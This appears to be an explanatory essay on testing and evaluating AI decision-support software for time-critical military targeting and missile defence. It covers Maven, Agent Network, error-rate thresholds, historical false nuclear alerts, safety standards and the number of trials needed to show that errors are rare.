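# Testing and evaluating AI for time-critical, life-threatening military decisions

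## Fast military decisions and how the systems that support them are tested

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. Armed forces have long used such software to forecast weather, model battles and match weapons to targets. Newer versions use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, propose which of them to attack and draft plans, often in seconds or minutes rather than the hours a staff once needed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and notes that products on the market often fit more than one category.

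A wrong output can kill the wrong people or leave a base undefended, so someone has to show that a system works well enough before a force relies on it. This work, called test and evaluation, consists of collecting evidence about how the system behaves under stated conditions (testing) and judging that evidence against stated criteria (evaluation). Its difficulty depends heavily on how long users have to decide.

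### Seconds, minutes and hours

Missile defence leaves the least time for decisions, so engineers automated much of it. The Patriot is a US ground-based battery of radar and interceptor missiles. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the US military headquarters for the Middle East, lists it among the weapons used in its 2026 campaign against Iran (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). A Patriot's computer classifies each object on the radar from features such as speed, height and flight path. In one mode an operator must approve each launch, while in the automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator stops it. Most of this automation is older and follows fixed rules.

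Some illustrative numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose a cruise missile flies at 300 metres per second, and hills hide it from the radar until it is 27 km away. The defenders must meet it 9 km out, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The missile covers the 18 km between those two points in 60 seconds, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to fly its 9 km. Launch must therefore come within 50 seconds of the missile's first appearance. If detection and tracking take 20 of those, 30 remain for the decision. In general:

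decision time = (D − d)/v − d/u − t

Here D is the distance at which the missile appears, d is the distance at which the interceptor must meet it, v and u are the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and t is the time for detection and tracking.

Everything a person might want to do has to fit into those 30 seconds, including asking whether the object is an airliner or a friendly jet, checking a second sensor, getting permission and giving the order. The time could also easily be shorter. A missile flying at 450 metres per second would leave only 10 seconds, and so would the original missile if it first appeared at 21 km. Better software that completed tracking in 5 seconds would leave 45 seconds for the decision, provided commanders used the extra time for checking.

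Military personnel usually have minutes to choose a weapon for a moving target. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War) describes a dynamic target as one that changes "while you're in the air because of improved intelligence", according to a briefing transcript that Iran Watch published. The main US software for this job is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live drone or satellite video. The user picks a target, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these by time to strike, distance and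 fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarize intelligence reports and draft courses of action, which are proposed plans for reaching an objective that set out the forces, weapons and timing. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven can also rank all the targets on a list by strategic importance. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

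Planning a larger operation takes hours or longer. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, uses AI agents for this work. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. According to a Breaking Defense item relayed in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, agents can build in hours a simulation scenario that used to take specialists weeks to code. The item also reports a test in which planning teams with the tool finished their mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Comparing teams with and without the tool is the right kind of test. But the digest does not name the organisation that ran it or give the number of teams, and the item promotes an eBook by Scale AI, Thunderforge's lead contractor, so the figure deserves some caution.

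Software can also move a task from one of these time scales to another. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat warnings into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving Air Force officer. A crew that receives a false warning may waste some fuel on a detour, but a false strike recommendation delivered just as fast is much more serious.

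### When a recommendation is nearly a decision

In principle, decision support differs from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. Probasco and colleagues count a system as decision support only if a human uses it to make a decision, which excludes missile guidance in the final approach and the control of drone swarms. US officials say their own systems only make recommendations. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a March 2026 video covered in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

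Whether a person controls the decision in practice depends on what they can do before time runs out. A missile crew might have 30 seconds to respond when the screen shows a hostile missile and recommends a launch. If checking this against a second source takes 40 seconds, the operator can approve or refuse but cannot find out which is right. Everyone on the base may die if the operator refuses, so approval becomes routine. The software's recommendation then determines the outcome, although a person pressed the button and remains responsible for it.

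Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks and 20 of those recommendations are wrong. Reviewers with time to check might catch 15, so that five wrong attacks go ahead, while reviewers with no time would catch none. In general, if a share e of recommendations is wrong and reviewers catch a share c of those, then e × (1 − c) of all recommendations are wrong and go ahead anyway. As c falls towards zero, the error rate of the human and machine together approaches that of the software alone. So unless a test shows that operators catch mistakes in the time they will really have, the software should meet the standard one would set for a weapon that acts alone.

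More time does not remove the problem entirely. A commander who chooses from five ranked options never sees a sixth that the software discarded.

The amount of checking done in the Iran campaign is not public, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight unclear. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the time for review as "exceedingly small" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

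CSIS is more confident. It argues in its explainer that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because users can validate the AI's labels inside the same interface. Testers would still have to measure whether tired users do this well hundreds of times a day.

### Testing, evaluation and the fielding decision

Testing normally has two stages. In the first, developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification and fix any failures. In the missile-defence example, they would play recorded and simulated radar data into the tracker and check whether it finishes within its 20 seconds. They would run an image detector like Maven's on pictures whose contents they already know. They would count its false alarms (treating something harmless or friendly as a threat or a lawful target) and its misses (failing to recognise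 a real threat or a lawful target). Because engineers control the conditions and can change one thing at a time, they can more easily trace a failure to its cause.

In an operational test, ordinary military users operate the system under conditions meant to resemble real use. The missile crew might be near the end of a shift, with several objects on the screen, constant radio traffic and a friendly jet whose identification transponder has failed. Testers check whether the crew fires at the right objects within 50 seconds and holds fire on the others. A system can pass the first stage and fail this one even when every component meets its specification, for instance because the display makes it hard to notice the one sign that the operator should wait.

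Evaluation adds a judgement to both. A test may find four false alarms per 100 objects, but evaluators must still decide whether four is acceptable. Their judgement is more trustworthy if they wrote down their criterion before they saw the result.

A responsible authority then decides whether to put the system into use (the fielding decision), weighing the test evidence against need, cost and time. It may accept a system with known faults because the alternative is no defence, restrict the system to some uses, or send it back. War adds pressure to approve systems, and so does current policy. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the leading developers' new models within 30 days of release.

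For Maven, the best-known public evidence comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. This is impressive evidence about pace and staffing, but the quoted passage includes no count of wrong targets, and an exercise is not combat. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of AI for real US strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Field records are also limited as evidence because harm also depends on how many strikes commanders order and where. Neither exercises nor field records can replace a test designed to count mistakes.

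### The case for speed

Advocates of faster decisions argue that the side that understands a situation first can act while its opponent is still working it out. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Concept holds that a force wins by out-thinking its opponent and deciding faster. Cooper said that AI tools let US leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and cut work that took hours or days to seconds. According to Klare, US officials valued Maven's pace in Iran because quick, repeated strikes kept Iranian forces from rebuilding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes commanders' interest to the amount of information they must combine quickly to make life-and-death decisions.

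Other countries reason similarly. The national statements that Probasco and colleagues collected include a Japanese plan to speed up decision-making with AI by 2027 and an Australian warning that adversaries who embrace the technology will probably have a "dramatically reduced decision-making cycle".

Another argument for using AI is that it could reduce errors. People under pressure make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor recalls. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports the view of Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that humans alone and machines alone both err, and that the right combination would "drastically reduce the errors". This claim can be tested, but it depends on people having time to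 do their half of the checking.

The case for fast decisions is strongest when the opponent sets the deadline, for example by firing a missile or by moving a mobile launcher that will be gone in ten minutes. Commanders can also have good reasons to hit fixed sites quickly, such as surprise, but they largely choose how many minutes a reviewer gets. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, about 4,000 of them dynamic, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in an account from Joint Base San Antonio. Planners had presumably listed most of the other 9,000 or so beforehand.

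Critics doubt that speed brings the benefits its supporters expect. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, said in the same article that in his experience civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

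How fast the forces learn and adopt AI is a different matter from how fast a crew must decide in combat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed the first in the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He wrote that "Speed wins" and, in the passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what its users intend. Even if a crew needs an answer within 30 seconds, the software that supplies it may need more than 30 days of testing.

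### The scale of use in Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US part of a joint US-Israeli campaign, began on February 28, 2026. With help from Maven, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By April 6, the 38th day, CENTCOM had counted more than 13,000, an average of about 340 a day. These averages don't measure how long anyone studied a given target, because many teams worked at once and planners had prepared many of the strikes in advance.

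Comparisons with earlier wars vary widely. Cooper described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The 2003 assault predates Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, so the two statements can both be true only if they measure different things.

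The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, rose about 45-fold and at one point reached roughly 20 billion. The results of this use are harder to establish, because the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran and the official strike count does not separate targets that software proposed from those that analysts found on their own.

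Maven has continued to spread, from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All US combatant commands use it, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

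O'Connor, citing the news site Axios, writes that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region, and the Pentagon had not published its findings on a first-day strike that hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. The strike totals show how fast the campaign moved, but they are poor evidence of how accurate it was or whether it achieved its purpose.

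### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a programme meant to be faster still. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

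Even so, it appears to shift more of the judgement to the software. In the Maven sequence above, a user begins by picking an object on the screen, whereas agents that scan continuously filter developments by importance and choose which options to show before any commander looks.

The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but its release gives no pass criteria, error rates or test dates. Oversight may also be difficult. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme says that tracking every agent's performance across the department is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

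The technology may also not be ready for this task. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said automated target recognition had "really earned its place", while automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Damchik was not speaking about Agent Network, and other officials may well disagree. But turning raw intelligence into options for a commander seems closer to analysis than to recognising a vehicle in a photograph, so good results from Maven's detectors would be little evidence of how well AI can do it.

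The Pentagon set a July deadline for first demonstrations of seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. The office that leads Agent Network and runs Maven has since changed its name from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office, and says its programmes continue "uninterrupted". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in late November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

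## How much error can be tolerated when mistakes kill

The pass criteria missing from the Agent Network announcement would have to include a tolerable error rate, meaning the highest acceptable frequency of a given mistake in a given use. The right figure depends on how much harm the mistake does, how often people use the system and whether they can undo the damage. A 1% error rate would be excellent for a service that suggests films, but in software that proposes targets it could mean more than a hundred wrong strikes within a few weeks.

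### When to act on a warning

Take a defender who must decide whether to fire at an unidentified object. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile. Firing is a mistake if the object is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, and this false alarm costs C_fa. Holding fire is a mistake if the object is hostile, and this miss costs C_miss. The expected cost of firing is therefore (1 − p) × C_fa, and the expected cost of holding fire is p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

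p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the firing threshold, which is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

A bad suggestion from a film service might waste ten minutes of the viewer's time, while a missed good film deprives the viewer of a pleasant evening. If the evening is worth four times as much as the ten minutes, the threshold for suggesting a film is a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance that the viewer will like it. The service should then suggest some films that the viewer will probably dislike, because the viewer can switch them off.

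Suppose a warship's radar shows an object closing fast that may be a missile, and a hit would kill 30 of the crew on average. If the only other possibility is a friendly jet with two people aboard, and only lives count, the threshold for firing is 2/(2 + 30), or about 6%. If the object could instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, as in the *Vincennes* case, the threshold is 290/(290 + 30), or about 91%, even though the radar picture might be identical.

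Firing at the wrong target and failing to fire at a real threat can both kill, so a system that fires less often isn't automatically safer. A crew that waits for 91% certainty will sometimes lose people to a missile it had thought 80% likely to be real. Counting lives also leaves out factors such as a commander's duty to the crew and the danger of starting a wider war, and the law of war forbids some attacks no matter how many lives they might save. People disagree about how to weigh these factors, and testing can't settle the disagreement.

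A nuclear launch warning is the extreme case. Launching on a false warning would start a war that could kill tens of millions of people. If the attack is real, waiting may lose the country's land-based missiles, but submarines could still retaliate, and launching early would not save the cities already under attack. The harm from a miss is therefore only the extra harm caused by waiting. If a false alarm is 1,000 times worse than that, the threshold for launching is about a 99.9% probability that the attack is real. Someone who considers losing the land-based missiles a disaster in itself might use a ratio of ten, which gives 91%.

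How likely an attack must be to justify a response depends on the response. A 1% chance of attack may justify sending bomber crews to their aircraft, because commanders can call them back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which forces may use decision-support software, and prepare those forces to change its settings as risk tolerance changes. This makes sense, but a more cautious setting usually produces fewer false alarms and more misses, so testers would need results for each setting that a unit may use.

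### What an alarm is worth when threats are rare

The firing rule helps only if the defender has a good estimate of p, and an alarm from an accurate system can be weak evidence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 radar tracks is hostile, and the system sounds an alarm for 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and 99,900 are harmless, so the system sounds 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

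During an attack, when perhaps 1 track in 10 is hostile, about 92% of the same system's alarms would be right. On a test range where half the objects are hostile, 99% would be right. The 99% figure alone therefore mostly reflects the testers' choice of targets. Detection and false-alarm rates are more useful because a commander can combine them with the share of hostile tracks expected in the field to estimate how often an alarm will be right.

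A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 98 of the 99 correct alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so an alarm from both sensors is right about 91% of the time. But a second screen adds nothing if both screens get their data from the same faulty computer.

One can also work backwards from the costs to a tolerable false-alarm rate. Let h be the share of tracks that are hostile and d the share of those that the system detects. Acting on every alarm does more good than harm, on average, only if the false-alarm rate f satisfies:

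f < h/(1 − h) × d × C_miss/C_fa

With 1 hostile track in 1,000 and 99% detection, the warship's highest tolerable false-alarm rate is about 1.5% if the harmless tracks are two-seat jets and about 0.01% if they are airliners. The system's 1% false-alarm rate is within the first limit but about a hundred times the second.

Even in the case that passes, the ship would destroy 999 friendly jets over those 100,000 tracks if every shot hit, killing 1,998 people to save 2,970 sailors. No navy would accept this if it could add another check, which suggests that the formula is better for ruling systems out than for approving them.

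### The false nuclear warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The Soviet Union never launched a nuclear attack on the United States, so every alarm that reported one was false. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, attributes the false alarm to test software that simulated an attack and somehow reached the live display. The same picture appeared at the bomber command's headquarters and in the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

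The Archive quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA. According to Gates, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski heard by telephone that night that 250 missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when word came that other warning systems showed no launches. Some staff had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

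In June 1980, a 46-cent chip apparently failed in a NORAD computer, and stray 2s appeared in routine messages that should have reported zero missiles. The messages showed 2 and then 200 incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. A declassified account published by the National Security Archive describes a Pentagon display that showed 220 missiles as having already landed. NORAD judged that there was no attack, because the radars and satellites had produced no data that could explain the display.

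Staff handled the November and June alarms roughly in line with the threshold, taking reversible steps on weak evidence while they checked independent sensors. This check is less reassuring when the sensor is wrong. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* documents an incident in October 1979 in which a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was left wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

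In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He was right, but his reasoning relied on a guess about American strategy.

After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent", in the translation quoted by the AI Incident Database. No useful warning system can meet that standard. US Defense Secretary Harold Brown was more realistic, telling Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert" and that human safeguards would prevent any irretrievable action.

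But those safeguards depend on circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarizes, argues that officials might have gone further if the false alerts had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The base-rate calculation supports this, because people in a crisis reasonably think an attack is already more likely, so they more readily believe the same faulty message.

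Others think the danger has been overstated. A commentary in Warrior Maven, a defence outlet, notes that a Senate investigation, Hart and Goldwater's *Report on Recent False Alerts* (1980), found that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference. That is the next stage after the conference calls of June 1980. This fairly corrects the more dramatic accounts, but a handful of alarms that stopped early is weak evidence that such alarms will almost always stop early.

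### From one decision to a whole campaign

Conventional strikes kill far fewer people per mistake, but there are many more of them. If a share e of strikes hits the wrong target, a campaign of N strikes will produce N × e wrong strikes on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − e)^N. The table applies these formulas to 13,000 strikes, about the number of targets that US forces hit in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign. The error rates are illustrative.

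| Share of strikes that are wrong | Expected wrong strikes in 13,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 130 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 12% |

A government could read the table from right to left to find the error rate it needs. If it would tolerate no more than five wrong strikes in a campaign of this size, the error rate must be below about 1 in 2,600. Mistakes tend to cluster, because one outdated database can put several wrong buildings on a target list.

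Faster software can lower the error rate and still increase the harm. Suppose a staff approves 1,000 strikes with a 2% error rate, and a new system lets it approve 3,000 with a 1% error rate. Wrong strikes rise from 20 to 30. The extra strikes might shorten the war enough to save lives overall, but the lower error rate is no evidence of that.

### What safety engineers already require

For decades, safety engineers have set numerical limits for dangerous machines. The main US military standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and by its probability, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. The probabilities below are examples from the standard, and programmes may replace them.

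| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

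"Catastrophic" covers any accident that could kill someone, so the matrix puts one death and 290 deaths in the same column. A system with a High rating is still allowed if the users' representative formally agrees and an official with the right authority then accepts the risk.

The risk level also depends on the unit a programme uses to count accidents, which may be missile firings, flight hours or years, among other options. Counted per strike, one wrong lethal strike in 10,000 is Remote, so the risk is Serious. But at that rate a campaign of 13,000 strikes has a 73% chance of at least one wrong lethal strike, so a programme that counted per campaign would call the same hazard Frequent and the risk High.

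For software, the Department considers failure probabilities "difficult at best" to determine, so it also asks how much control the software has:

- Category 1 software acts on its own, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention.
- Category 2 software leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately.
- Category 3 software needs someone to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, and has redundant, independent safeguards.
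- Category 4 software supplies safety-related information for decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

If a failure could kill, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of software in categories 1 and 2. They may skip the code in category 3, and both the design and the code in category 4. The missile crew's display belongs in category 1 or 2, because the crew had 30 seconds to decide but needed 40 to check. A programme office could be tempted to put such target-recommendation software in category 4 because a person formally decides.

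Reading a trained AI model's code also reveals fairly little, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned from data. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar on Army aviation from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, describes policies affected by AI and other recent changes as "lacking detailed guidance".

The standard mainly addresses accidents. The 2012 text defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, which fits a shell exploding in its barrel better than an accurate bomb on the wrong building. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is MIL-STD-882E with an amendment called Change 1. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, two Pentagon safety officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), explain that the amendment defined civilian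 harm and added mitigating it to the requirements that programmes should identify. They list no numerical limit among the changes. In a second presentation, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), they report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, might follow. In a May 1 supplement to its safety rules, the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to 882E.

Civil aviation has a stricter standard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. British regulators derived this figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had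 about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

The FAA warns that meeting the numerical limit isn't enough. No single failure must be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA does not think engineers can yet quantify flight crews' errors.

Such a strict standard is easier to justify for airliners because grounding a suspect aircraft kills nobody, while switching off a suspect missile defence might cost lives. Aircraft parts also tend to fail at fairly predictable rates, while an enemy will study a targeting system to deceive it. Targeting software can also work as its designers specified and still choose the wrong building because its data are old. At 340 targets a day, a force would need about 8,000 years to make a billion targeting decisions, so it could hardly show that it met the standard by counting mistakes.

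The rule against single failures transfers much better. In 1980 a faulty chip did little harm because the radars and satellites did not depend on it. In targeting, the rule would forbid a strike based on one model's label without independent confirmation.

Another useful measure, from industrial safety, is the probability that a protective function fails when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) sets out four safety integrity levels based on this probability. Level 1 allows a failure probability of 1% to 10%, and level 4 allows 0.001% to 0.01%. Human review of AI recommendations is a protective function. Reviewers who catch 15 of 20 wrong recommendations, as in the earlier example, fail 25% of the time and would not reach even level 1.

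### "No worse than a human"

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, note that some people want to replace such thresholds with average human performance. The idea is appealing because human crews also make fatal mistakes, as the *Vincennes* showed, and rejecting a system that makes half as many would lead to more deaths.

But "no worse" is ambiguous when there are two kinds of mistake. Suppose human operators miss 10% of hostile tracks and raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones, while a machine misses 1% and raises false alarms on 1%. The machine's maker could truthfully advertise that it detects 99% of hostile tracks, compared with 90% for people. If the harmless objects among the warship's 100,000 tracks were two-seat jets, the humans' mistakes would kill about 500 people and the machine's about 2,000.

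The comparison between AI and human error also depends on which humans are used as the baseline. An exhausted operator with 30 seconds to decide is the right baseline for missile defence, but not for a strike on a fixed building that an analyst could have studied for a day. A hundred copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of different analysts will partly differ.

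Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a risk measure altogether, because AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures. In their view, safety engineering is about the harm a system may cause while carrying out its purpose, regardless of whether a person used to do the job. This is a good argument against using the average human as the only standard, but a weaker one against using human performance as a minimum. A system that makes more harmful mistakes than the people it replaces, on the same cases and with the same time, should clearly fail. In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues expect the public, the law and soldiers to require more than this minimum from autonomous systems.

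### Are the thresholds for military AI too weak?

Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI developers more broadly of weakening the thresholds that other safety-critical and defence systems have to meet. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and Manhattan Project veteran. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks of living. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

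Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both and justify it by citing a race with China. They object in particular to general tests of a model's capabilities, which reveal little about the hazards of a specific military use. Their main Pentagon example is Task Force Lima, which was supposed to create a framework for evaluating large AI models. They write that it chose capability tests over established safety methods and that a unit for rapid experimentation replaced it.

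The developer shouldn't choose the threshold. The missing pass criteria for Agent Network are consistent with the claim that AI systems face weaker criteria than older weapons. But classified programmes may have criteria that outsiders can't see, so the public record doesn't show that the claim is true. MIL-STD-882E already lets officials accept High risks, so they could field a dangerous AI system without weakening any written rule.

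The comparison with nuclear power gives little weight to missed threats. Operators can shut down a doubtful reactor and draw power from elsewhere, while a ship's crew under attack may have no other defence. For the crew, an error limit copied from civilian industry could cause more deaths than it prevents. Whether delay generally does more harm than error is a separate policy dispute, but the answer surely differs between targets. Another day of checking would probably have done little harm for many of the fixed sites in Iran, and for such targets a limit close to the civilian ones seems reasonable.

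## How many trials it takes to show that fatal errors are rare

Once someone has chosen a tolerable error rate, testers have to show that the system meets it. The most direct way is to run the system many times and count its errors, but the lower the tolerable rate, the more runs this takes.

Let p be the tolerable failure rate per trial, such as the share of harmless vehicles that software may label as targets. A system that fails at exactly this rate has a probability of 1 − p of getting through one trial without a failure, and of (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent trials. Testers want the second probability to be small, because it is the chance that an unacceptable system passes by luck. By convention they often limit it to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

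n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The table also shows how many trials testers need if the system fails once or twice during testing.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
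| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

To show that a system stays within a limit of five wrong strikes in 13,000, testers would need about 7,800 recommendations without a mistake. To show that it meets the warship's limit of about 0.01% false alarms on airliner tracks, they would need 30,000 such tracks without a false alarm.

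The 95% is the chance that the test catches a system that fails, on average, once in 100 trials. The chance that a system that passed is good also depends on what share of the systems tested were good. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 90 fail at that rate and 10 never fail. If each must complete 299 trials without a failure, all 10 good systems will pass, but so will four or five of the bad ones, and about 30% of the systems that pass will be bad.

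### When a trial fails or the conditions vary

If one of the 299 trials fails, testers have shown only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. If they then carry on to 473 trials and apply the next column of the table, a system with a 1% failure rate gets a second chance to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Testers should therefore fix the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before they start.

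A test that permits no failures needs the fewest trials, but it can reject good systems. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the rate the requirement allows, would still fail the 299-trial test 26% of the time. With 473 trials and one permitted failure, the same system would fail the test only about 8% of the time.

All these figures are averages over the mix of conditions the testers chose. A targeting system's performance may depend on the weather, time of day, terrain, viewing angle, jamming, camouflage, nearby civilians, sensor type, data age and operator workload. If each of these ten factors has three levels, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Running 299 trials in each would take about 17.7 million trials. One successful trial in each would show that the average failure rate is low, but would leave open a failure rate as high as 95% in any single combination.

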